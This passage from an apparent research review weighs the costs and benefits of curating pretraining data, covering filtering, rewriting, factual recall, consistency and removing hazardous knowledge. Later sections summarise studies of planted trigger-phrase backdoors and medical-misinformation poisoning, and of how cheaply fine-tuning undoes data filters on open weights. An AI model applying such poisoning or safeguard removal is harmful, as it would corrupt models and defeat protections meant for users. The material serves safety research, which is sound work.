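The formula could not give the best share even with a reliable value of m, because it treats m as fixed, when m depends on how much the developer spends on curation. The first filters remove obvious junk, and later ones make finer distinctions. In the invented example below, an uncurated run would take a million GPU-hours.

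| Hours spent on curation | Multiplier | Hours of training | Total hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 50,000 | 3 | 333,000 | 383,000 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 250,000 | 350,000 |
| 200,000 | 5 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| 400,000 | 5.5 | 182,000 | 582,000 |
| 800,000 | 6 | 167,000 | 967,000 |

The option with 100,000 hours of curation has the lowest total, with data work taking 29 percent of it. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 hours raises the multiplier from 4 to 5, but the extra 100,000 hours of curation save only 50,000 hours of training. The total in the last row is still just under break-even, but 83 percent of it goes to data, and it is more than 600,000 hours higher than the best option's total. A developer should stop curating when the next hour of curation would save less than an hour of training.

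This condition also gives a formula for the best share. Suppose that raising curation spending by 1 percent raises m by s percent. The total, K + C/m, is then smallest when K = s × C/m, so

best share = s/(1 + s)

The same share gives the best model for a fixed budget. A share of 80 percent is best only if s is 4, meaning that doubling the spending on curation multiplies m by 16. If doubling it raised m by a fifth, the best share would be about 21 percent.

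The essay's evidence doesn't show what s is, because none of its multipliers come from comparing different levels of spending on the same project. In some of the projects, data work took very little compute. The author calculates that the 80,000 hours behind FineWeb are 1.6 percent of a 5-million-hour training run, and concludes that developers underinvest in filtering and should use much larger models to score pages. A large multiplier from a filter that takes little compute is an excellent reason to use that filter, but it's weak evidence about how much another million hours of data work would add.

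Whether more careful scoring is worth the compute depends on the size of the training run. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues trained a small model to imitate Llama-3-70B's scores, and scoring all 15 trillion tokens with it took 6,000 GPU-hours. Using Llama-3-70B directly would have taken 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at 2 FLOP per parameter for each token read, or about 2.4 million GPU-hours. Suppose the small model's filter gives a multiplier of 2. To save more compute overall, the Llama filter would need a multiplier of more than 30 on a run that would take 5 million GPU-hours uncurated, but only 2.2 on a run ten times as large. More careful scoring might be worthwhile for the largest models, even if it makes no sense for most others.

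The break-even share is too low in one case, when curated text takes a model to a score that no amount of baseline compute would reach. There is then no finite m, and a developer has to estimate what the better model is worth in money. Will Depue (2026), in *A Stargate for Data*, argues that buying such data becomes more valuable as models improve. A dataset that raises performance by 1 percent may justify a very high price if it takes a system from doing 99 percent of a job to doing all of it. Depue mainly has specialized expert data in mind, not filtered web pages, but the argument would apply to any text that supplies a missing ability.

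### The cost of rewriting

Filtering takes a mostly fixed amount of compute, since developers can score a dataset once and use it for a training run of any size. Rewriting takes more compute with every token it produces. A generator with G parameters needs about 2G FLOP for each token it reads or writes, while training a model with N parameters takes 6N FLOP per token.

The tests in *BeyondWeb* provide realistic proportions. DatologyAI trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens, half of them real web text and half rewritten versions of the same 10 billion tokens. Suppose that the generator has 3 billion parameters and writes as many tokens as it reads:

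- Rewriting: 2 × (3 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP
- Training: 6 × (1 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Rewriting doubles the total compute, so it is worthwhile only if the multiplier m is above 2. More generally, with the same half-and-half mix, the condition is m > 1 + G/(3N). The number of training tokens cancels because rewriting compute and training compute are both proportional to it.

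Counting FLOP understates the GPU time that rewriting takes relative to training, because generating text uses a chip less efficiently. The last column below therefore uses GPU-hours, scaled from FinePhrase's 30 GPU-hours per billion tokens and the 27 GPU-hours it takes to train a 7-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens.

| Size of the trained model | Multiplier needed, counting FLOP | Multiplier needed, counting GPU-hours |
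| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 2.0 | 7.9 |
| 8 billion | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 70 billion | 1.01 | 1.1 |

The required multiplier falls because the generator stays the same size, and making it larger has shown little benefit in experiments. For a 1-billion-parameter model, rewriting almost never saves compute overall if only one model uses the text. For an 8-billion-parameter model, *BeyondWeb*'s 7.7-fold reduction in training tokens would save several times as much compute as the rewriting uses. A developer whose data was already good would see a smaller reduction and might save no compute overall.

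### Reuse, failed experiments and AI agents

A trained model is usually out of date within a year or so, but its training text can be reused for later models. Curation can therefore be worthwhile even if no single model saves enough compute to justify it. The 80,000-hour project with a multiplier of 2 also breaks even if four models share the data and each would have used 40,000 hours without curation, since each then saves 20,000 hours.

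Developers reuse data in this way. The essay's examples include SmolLM2, SmolLM3 and Apertus, which all trained on FineWeb or datasets derived from it, and three generations of Nvidia's Nemotron models, which used Nemotron-CC. Arcee's two smaller Trinity models trained on a mix that combined an earlier model's dataset with much more mathematics and code. But datasets age. Facts go out of date, test questions leak into public text, and a legal dispute can make a source unusable. A filter that suited last year's compute budget may also be too strict for this year's.

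Failed experiments, however, raise the cost. Penedo and colleagues first removed near-duplicates across all 96 web snapshots at once, which cut the text from 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion. Models trained on the result scored far below models trained on RefinedWeb. In one old snapshot, the tenth of the text they kept was worse than the text they deleted, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. When they removed duplicates only within each snapshot, they kept 20 trillion tokens, and models trained on them matched those trained on RefinedWeb.

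They then looked for new cleaning rules. They collected more than 50 statistics about the text, such as the share of lines ending in punctuation, and turned them into 16 candidate rules. After training test models on 28 billion tokens each, they kept three of the rules, which together removed about 22 percent of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1 percent. The team usually trained two models for each version of the data, which would take about 10,000 GPU-hours for 16 rules.

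Pleias had a similar experience with SYNTH. The final corpus took 6,145 GPU-hours to generate, and at least 43 percent of all the hours spent generating text went into material that Pleias did not use. An estimate of curation costs based on the finished dataset can easily miss half of them.

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could make this search cheaper because proposing a rule, writing the code, launching a test run and comparing the scores is well-defined work with a clear measure of success. Leading companies plan to automate much more. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale to mean that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI do the research that improves AI.

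Agents save researchers' time, but the test models still need GPUs. If proposing an experiment costs almost nothing, a developer may well run more of them and spend more on GPUs. The saving will be greatest where wages are most of the cost, as they may have been for FineWeb.

Better data may also become harder to find. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that curation has so far mostly brought training data closer to the best that human experts can produce. Filters remove text far below that level, and rewriting adds text near it. To go beyond expert level, models have to create better examples than any they have seen, which takes a lot of compute. According to the paper, this will probably slow progress without stopping it, and the effect may be small, since data in many fields is already close to expert level and progress there has not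 obviously slowed.

### What companies spend

Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models they released.

| Company | Period of research spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
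| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. The essay's premise that most development compute goes to the final training run is therefore false for these three companies. But nobody outside the companies knows how much of the rest went to data work, and the essay is about open projects, which may divide their budgets differently.

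The percentages have wide margins of error. They also cover more than pretraining, because Denain and Wu's final runs include later training stages. MiniMax's share includes a video model that accounts for about 40 percent of its estimated training costs. Without that model, the share is about 12 percent, which is probably somewhat too low because the total still includes the video model's research costs.

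These figures change what a compute multiplier is worth to a company. If final runs take a tenth of research compute, halving the compute they use saves only 5 percent of the total. Curation is worth more if better data also makes experiments cheaper, or if the company keeps its budget the same and trains a better model.

Company accounts seldom show spending on data separately. Epoch AI divides the expenses of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into research compute, compute for serving customers, staff and "other". Research compute was 42 percent of Anthropic's estimated expenses in 2025, 45 percent of MiniMax's in the first nine months of that year and 59 percent of Z.ai's in the first half. If MiniMax and Z.ai recorded data purchases under "other", they were at most 27 percent of MiniMax's expenses and 15 percent of Z.ai's, and probably much less, since "other" also includes things like marketing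 and rent.

Two accounts of Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026, give detailed figures for compute but none for data. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that the company spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter, against revenue of $11.6 billion, and had signed infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, adds figures from a November amendment. Compute and infrastructure cost $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than half of it in the third quarter, and total commitments had reached about $895 billion. These sums include the cost of serving customers.

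The available estimates of spending on data are much smaller. Depue, who has worked as a researcher at OpenAI, puts spending on data vendors at roughly $7 billion a year, excluding what AI companies spend on data internally. Anthropic alone spent more than that on compute in one quarter.

Most of the $7 billion may be unrelated to pretraining. Besides pretraining text, Depue's total includes expert demonstrations and reinforcement learning tasks, which are used mainly in later stages. Mercor, which supplies expert labor, has a rumored revenue of $2 billion, which would be more than a quarter of the total. A later section covers license fees for text, which are a separate and better documented part of the market.

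OpenAI forecast that it would spend $500 million a year on acquiring training data, later falling to $200 million, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. These figures are not broken down by training stage either. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's research and development cost $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, so $500 million would be about 6 percent of the 2024 cost or 3 percent of the 2025 cost.

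Depue expects the opposite, that AI companies will spend over $100 billion a year on data by 2030 as free text runs out and they turn to private archives and paid experts. The two forecasts may cover different things, since a company can buy less existing text while hiring far more people to write new material.

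## Does curated data make models more accurate and consistent?

Changing the training text can raise a model's recall of facts by several percentage points, about as much as making the model several times larger. But the mix that gives the best average benchmark score is often not the one that improves recall the most. There is little evidence on whether curation makes models more consistent, because the broadest test of consistency compares finished models whose developers keep their training data secret.

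### High averages and weak recall

In their report on phi-4, Abdin and colleagues compare it with other models on MMLU and on SimpleQA, whose short questions are mostly about obscure facts. The two tests rank the models very differently:

| Model | Parameters | MMLU | SimpleQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| phi-3 | 14 billion | 77.9 | 7.6 |
| phi-4 | 14 billion | 84.8 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 79.9 | 5.4 |
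| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 85.3 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 86.3 | 20.9 |

Phi-4 nearly matches models five times its size on MMLU but recalls far fewer facts. Within the Qwen family, a model with five times as many parameters scores 4.8 points higher on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. The large Qwen and Llama models are almost the same size and score within about a point of each other on MMLU, but Llama scores twice as high on SimpleQA. Different training text is a likely reason for the gap, but the two companies also trained their models differently after pretraining.

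Microsoft's experiments during phi-4's development are better evidence because they mostly changed only the training text. One test model with 13 billion parameters was trained only on synthetic text. It scored 12.1 points higher than phi-3 on HumanEval's programming problems and 0.8 points higher on MMLU, but 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA. When rewritten web pages made up half of the training text, the loss on TriviaQA shrank to 7.7 points. The rewritten pages evidently contained some facts that the other synthetic text lacked.

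Abdin and colleagues then compared mixes for the final model, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens of each. A mix dominated by synthetic text scored 0.8 points higher on average than the mix they eventually chose, but 3.0 points lower on TriviaQA. A mix of synthetic text and filtered web pages had the same average as the chosen mix and scored 6.9 points higher on TriviaQA. With the same model size and training compute, these two mixes differed by less than 1 point on average but by almost 10 in factual recall, so a developer who looked only at the average would have picked the one with worse recall.

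In the Apple team's longer runs, the DCLM classifier likewise raised MMLU scores while TriviaQA fell slightly.

### How often a fact appears

A model is more likely to learn a fact that it sees often. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this in *Physics of Language Models* using biographies of imaginary people, each with a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a place of work. They drew almost all of these details at random from fixed lists, so they could calculate how many bits of information there were to learn. Picking one of 300 universities, for example, takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. A whole biography comes to about 48 bits, not counting the name.

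They trained small GPT-2-style models on these biographies and used how well each model predicted the facts to calculate the least information it must have stored. Models that saw each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, almost regardless of size and shape. Those that saw each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter.

A developer can therefore use a larger model to make up for facts appearing less often in the training data. A model needs twice as many parameters to store a given set of facts if each appears 100 times in training instead of 1,000. The larger model needs a fifth of the training compute under the rule C ≈ 6ND (compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens), because it trains on a tenth of the text, but it costs more to run.

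At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. Phi-4 has twice as many parameters, which casts some doubt on Abdin and colleagues' explanation that it invents facts because it is too small. It may instead have seen most obscure facts too rarely. However, a real model also has to use its parameters for grammar, reasoning and everything else it learns.

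How a fact is worded matters as well as how often it appears. When each biography appeared only in one fixed set of six sentences, models could complete those sentences but could answer almost no questions about the people in them. Models that saw the same facts in many wordings could answer such questions. Rephrasing training text may therefore help a model use facts it would otherwise only recite.

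*Kimi K2* (2025), the report on a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a test of rephrasing on real text. The researchers continued training an early version of the model on Wikipedia-style text in three ways. A language model rephrased the text, and an automatic check compared each new passage with its source.

| Training text | Passes | SimpleQA accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
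| Original text | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.9% |

The model was trained on a similar amount of text in each case, so the gain of 5.2 points came from the rewriting. That is slightly more than Qwen gained from having five times as many parameters, but the two models are too different for more than a rough comparison. The figures exclude the compute used to write ten new versions.

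Variety of wording can't explain most of the gain. A single rewritten version repeated ten times is no more varied than the original repeated ten times, yet it accounts for 3.6 of the 5.2 points. The rewriting model may have stated the facts more directly, in something closer to question-and-answer form. For the real training run, Moonshot rewrote each collection at most twice, so it apparently did not think ten versions were worth the extra compute. The report lists factual accuracy and unintended toxicity among the unsolved problems of using rewritten text at larger scale.

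### How junk text takes up capacity

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested what happens when useful facts make up only an eighth of the training text. The other seven eighths were biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other imaginary people, most of whom the model never saw twice. They compared each model's capacity for the useful facts with that of a model trained on the useful text alone:

| Appearances of each useful fact | Other text | Training time | Capacity for useful facts |
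| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | None | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | Junk | 8 | as low as 1/20 |
| 300 | Junk | 24 | about 1/3 |
| 600 | Junk | 48 | about 2/3 |
| 1,000 | Junk | 80 | about 3/4 |
| 100 | Junk, with useful text labeled | 8 | about 1/2 |
| 300 | Junk, with useful text labeled | 24 | 1 |

Even with 80 times as much training, the model trained with the junk still stored fewer facts than the model trained without it. In this artificial case, removing the junk has a compute multiplier of more than 80 for storing facts, compared with the multipliers of 2 to 5 that filters achieve on benchmarks.

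In the labeled runs, every useful biography began with a special token, much as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia article. The model learned to give more weight to text that began with the token, even though its meaning was never specified. This recovered most of the lost capacity without removing any data.

The figure of 80 is close to a worst case, because the junk looked exactly like the useful text and consisted of random facts that no model could compress. When Allen-Zhu and Li instead used junk that repeated facts about only 1,000 people, it did no harm. Much of the junk on the web, such as menus and advertisements, is also repetitive, and a model can often recognize it from its style.

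These results seem to contradict Mohri and colleagues, who found that large models trained for long enough do best on unfiltered text. One likely reason is that their model had spare capacity. It had 1 billion parameters and trained on a sample of 670 million tokens, so at 2 bits per parameter it had room for about 3 bits of facts per token. Kimi K2, with 1.04 trillion parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, has room for about 0.13 bits per token. A model with so little room cannot store everything in its training data, so junk is more likely to displace something useful. Mohri and colleagues also measured average loss, which would barely change if a model lost a few rare facts.

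### False statements in the training text

A model can also learn errors that are in its training text. Quality filters do little to prevent this because they do not check whether a page is true.

Mohri and colleagues looked for false statements in the unfiltered crawl. They took questions with known answers from four MMLU subjects, used keywords to find web documents related to each question, and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each document supported the answer, contradicted it or did neither. The table gives the average number of documents per question:

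| Subject | Supporting | Contradicting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

Supporting documents outnumber contradicting ones by at least 12 to 1 in every subject. If a model learns whichever answer appears more often in its training data, it should get these facts right even without a filter. But the check was brief and relied on another model's judgment. It also covered exam subjects with rare technical keywords, and few people have a motive to lie about those subjects. The ratio could be much lower for vaccines, diets or miracle cures.

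Two studies from 2025 suggest that a small amount of harmful training text can make a model less reliable. In one, Alber and co-authors replaced 0.001 percent of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation. The model gave harmful medical answers more often but scored as well as a clean model on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would have missed the problem.

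Souly and co-authors studied planted documents that teach a model a hidden behavior triggered by a particular phrase. They found that the number of documents needed stayed roughly constant as the models and their training sets grew, so adding more clean text did not dilute the attack. This result may not apply to ordinary false claims, because a planted trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training text, while a false claim about the capital of France competes with thousands of true ones. Misinformation probably does the most damage on subjects where the training text contains few true statements. More compute would not obviously help there, since a model that fits its training text better also fits the errors better.

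### Can clean text alone prevent hallucination?

False statements that a model presents as fact are usually called hallucinations. In their survey *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) trace them to the data, the training and the way a model generates its answers, and note that these causes can compound. Some researchers think that the data, or at least errors in it, matters least.

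Kalai and co-authors argued in 2025 that a model would hallucinate even if every sentence in its training text were true. Pretraining teaches a model to produce plausible text. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn it almost perfectly, but nothing about a stranger's name reveals their birthday. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and co-authors expect a pretrained model to get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. They also blame hallucination on tests that reward guessing, because later training then favors models that guess.

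Abdin and colleagues found that phi-4 at first almost never declined questions it couldn't answer. When asked about an invented person with a plausible name, it sometimes produced a false biography. They collected trivia questions, ran phi-4 on each one several times, and trained it to decline the questions it usually got wrong.

Extra training to decline some questions made phi-4 more honest but lowered its SimpleQA score. The "Phi-4 Technical Report" illustrates the effect with a hypothetical model that at first answers every question, getting 6 percent right and 94 percent wrong. After training, it gets 3 percent right and 3 percent wrong and declines the rest. It now makes about a thirtieth as many false statements, yet its score falls slightly because the scoring formula gives too little credit for avoiding errors. Phi-4's score of 3.0 is partly a result of this training, before which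 it scored higher than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. The losses on TriviaQA came from models that had not had this training, so they are better evidence about the effect of the training text.

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, attribute models' false statements to rare facts. Suppose the training text mentions a thousand times that brand A's shoes are red and once that brand B's are blue. A model that ignores the brand and always gives "red" a probability of 1,000/1,001 has an average loss of only about 0.008 on these sentences. Learning to distinguish the brands would barely reduce that loss, so training does little to teach the difference. The model then says that brand B's shoes are red, although every sentence it read was true.

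In many cases the model has at least partly learned the right answer. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, answered 13.1 percent of the questions in PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects, correctly. For 31.6 percent of them, the right answer was among the several answers it considered most likely. On questions made from Wikidata, a public database of facts, the figures were 20.7 and 67.0 percent. (Some of these hits are probably luck, since a question about someone's occupation has only so many plausible answers.)

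The PretrainRL method collects a model's most likely wrong answers to a question and trains it to prefer the true one, while continuing ordinary training on the facts. The table gives PopQA accuracy before training, after ordinary training alone and after the full method:

| Model | Before | Ordinary training on facts | PretrainRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.1% | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
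| Llama 3 8B | 23.7% | 13.4% | 50.2% |

Doubling the model's size from 4 to 8 billion parameters added 3.3 points, while ordinary training on facts added 16.9 points to the smaller model. This is one of the more direct comparisons of data with model size, but it favors data because the method trains on lists of facts much like those in the test. Training on more true statements can also make a model less accurate. Llama's accuracy fell by 10 points with ordinary training, but more than doubled with the full method.

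Liu and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in how pretraining works, not in dirty data. But an uneven spread of facts is also a property of the data. Rewriting or repeating pages about neglected subjects would change it, though removing false pages would not. Liu and colleagues advise against altering the text because it could introduce new biases. Their warning is reasonable, but developers already change the balance whenever they filter or mix sources. A strict filter can even remove rare facts entirely by discarding the only pages that mention them.

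Correct text can also be the wrong text for a particular model. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* describes an experiment with fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. Its researchers, from the University of Washington and Stanford, taught a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to write biographies and then checked its claims about new people. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports these results:

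| Fine-tuning text | Correct claims |
| --- | --- |
| None | 29.6% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% |
| The model's own text, keeping claims that Wikipedia supports | 69.5% |
| The model's own text, keeping claims that it appears to believe | 76.6% |

The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to predict whether a claim was true, and used it to estimate which claims the model represented as true. Text selected this way produced a more accurate model than the Wikipedia text did, even though it contained more errors. This may be because training on familiar facts teaches a model to keep to what it has already learned, whereas training on unfamiliar facts teaches it to make claims without a basis. All the fine-tuned versions also wrote much shorter answers, with around 10 claims each instead of 63, and declined about 30 percent of the requests, so part of their advantage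 over the original model comes from making fewer claims.

The result does not apply directly to pretraining, where a model has no earlier knowledge to stay within and has to learn its facts from the text. Still, it means the most accurate text is not automatically the best choice at every stage of training.

None of these experiments compares the accuracy of two models built on the same budget, one with the money spent on curation and the other with it spent on compute. Moonshot's test leaves out the cost of rewriting, and the Qwen models of different sizes also had different training costs. The capacity experiment comes closest because it includes training times for clean and mixed text, but its facts are invented and its clean text took no effort to separate from the junk.

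### Consistency across repeated and reworded questions

A model may know a fact and still sometimes give the wrong answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google, measured how often this happens with tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a simple rule for rearranging letters. It has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, and the questions in each group test the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a different layout.

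Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four picked at random from the six are all right is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(c,4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. The group's score is the product of these chances across its four questions. One wrong answer out of a group's 24 lowers the score from 1 to 5/15, or one third.

| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries in a group |
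| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on a single try but by 29.4 points when every answer has to be right. The second comparison is more useful to a company that wants to automate a task without checking each result. Kelly and colleagues kept only exam questions that at least one model had failed during testing, so models would make fewer errors on ordinary questions.

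In most failures, the model has at least some of the skill being tested. Each of the 18 models got at least one of the 16 answers right in 98.5 percent or more of the groups. For the 12 best models, most groups with any failures had them on only one question. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

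Larger models are usually more consistent, but Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored lower than the mid-range Gemini 4 Neon. Giving a model more time to reason before it answers also helps. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35.3 to 67.6 percent on the stricter measure, and Gemini 4 Carbon from 63.1 to 80.5. Developers can therefore spend more compute on each answer, as well as improving the training text or adding training compute. Extra reasoning works much better for text and symbols than for images, and errors in reading images account for 73 percent of the wrong answers.

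One type of error does seem linked to the training text. In 8 percent of the wrong answers, the model solved a well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the changed detail. This resembles the shoe example, in which the model gives the common answer instead of the correct one. More varied training examples might reduce such errors.

Kelly and colleagues tested finished models that differ in size, training text and later training, so their results cannot isolate the effect of curation. A direct test would not be hard to run, because the FineWeb team and others have already trained pairs of models that differ only in their text. Researchers could ask both models in a pair the same simple factual questions, several times and in several wordings, to see whether better text makes a model more consistent or only raises its average accuracy.

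## What does removing harmful text buy, and at what price?

Removing text about a dangerous subject before training can make a model much worse at that subject while leaving its other abilities almost unchanged. For a large model, filtering takes a small share of the training compute. But anyone who has the model's weights and suitable text can restore the knowledge with little compute. Filtering also works less well against toxic language, which doesn't depend on knowing particular facts.

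Developers say little about their own filters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual material and personal data before training and lists filters for individual harms as future work. The detailed evidence comes from research projects.

### Filtering whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a 6.9-billion-parameter model from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They tested the model with WMDP-Bio, which has multiple-choice questions about related but harmless facts.

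Their filter starts with a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. A simple program searches every training document for the listed terms and passes about 92 percent without further checks. A small classifier is then run on documents with two or more listed terms to select which to remove. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes them all.

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the classifier used 0.83 percent as many FLOP as training the model. The whole filtering run occupied 80 H100s for a day and a half, or about 2,900 GPU-hours. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, report that training a model of the same size on the same amount of text took about 20,000 H100-hours. Filtering therefore took about a seventh as much GPU time as one training run. This is a much larger share than the FLOP estimate, perhaps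 because the blocklist runs on CPUs while the GPUs sit idle.

When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated tests did not fall. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, filtering helped less than circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

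Filtered models could still use a relevant fact when a passage they were given contained it, so a search tool could supply much of what the filter removed. Circuit breaking prevented models from using facts supplied this way. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding deliberately false biology to the training text, but this worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores.

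In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic found a smaller effect from removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six kinds of classifier on artificial examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, following written instructions, did best with an F1 score of 0.96, but it was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so they used a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task, which scored 0.94.

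The filter lowered accuracy on questions about weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the margin over guessing. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, prose, code, or ordinary chemistry and biology, though the mathematics results were noisy. When they added Sonnet as a second check, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained without any filter. The artificial examples were evidently a poor guide to real web pages.

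### Filtering single tokens

Filtering by document is imprecise because one document can mix harmful and harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, because small models learn too little about weapons to be tested on them. Only about 23 percent of the documents in its training set had no medical tokens. In the documents that a classifier flagged as medical, about half of the tokens were not medical. A document filter therefore misses medical passages in some documents and removes harmless text from others.

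To label individual tokens, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many with a recognizable meaning. They found 600 medical features and counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or activated one and stood next to a medical token. This method required too much compute for the full dataset, so they trained a smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical. The classifier uses the text both before and after a token, since a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security.

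They then filtered in two ways. Masking leaves medical tokens in the model's input but does not train the model to predict them. Removal skips that training too, and replaces each medical token in the input with a placeholder.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. For each filtered model, they estimated a compute multiplier, the fraction of that model's compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, the multiplier was about 1/30 for document filtering and less than 1/7,000 for token removal.

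At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size. A 7,000-fold gap in compute therefore means that the 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters. No model in the main experiment was that small, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extrapolating the unfiltered curve to smaller models. The exact number is less certain than the trend, which is that the gap widens as compute grows because filtered models improve more slowly on medical text.

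The largest models with token filtering scored near chance on two medical exams. In free-form answers, they were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. A model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes when asked how adults get botulism. Filtering had removed the knowledge without training the model to answer "I don't know".

Refusal training can address this. Rathi and Radford trained the models to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model whose training data had individual tokens removed declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining many ordinary ones. The model whose training data had whole documents removed declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

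Among the abilities meant to be kept, filtering slightly weakened biology and caused no noticeable loss in other subjects. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering harmed biology less than document filtering. Stricter filtering caused larger losses in every subject.

By the usual FLOP counts, training the classifier and running it over the text would take about a fifth as much compute as training the 1.8-billion-parameter model. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained with the same ratio of text to parameters, the share would fall to about 0.2 percent, because the classifier stays the same size. But the filter has to run from the start of training, because starting it 40 percent of the way through made it about ten times less effective.

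### How easily can someone undo the filter?

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train it further. O'Brien and colleagues note that a few hundred steps or fewer of this fine-tuning usually undo safeguards added after pretraining. Their models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not bring back the filtered knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard added after pretraining.

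Those 305 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the original training text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. This estimate assumes an attacker already has suitable text. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, so finding or writing the text may be the harder part.

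Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models and measured the cost of recovering the lost performance. The larger the model, up to 3 billion parameters, the more the filter reduced its performance on viral proteins. Performance on other proteins barely changed. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing.

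Developers can make it harder for a model to relearn a filtered subject by training it to predict some of the removed text less well. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents, then added one step every 50 steps of pretraining that made the model worse at predicting some of those documents. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers their models of about 1 billion parameters had to train on to predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. RMU is a method applied after pretraining that disrupts the model's internal representation of a subject.

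| Method | Tokens needed | General loss compared with no filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | −0.02 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | +0.06 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | +0.06 |
| Document filtering with suppression steps | 2.09 million | +0.01 |

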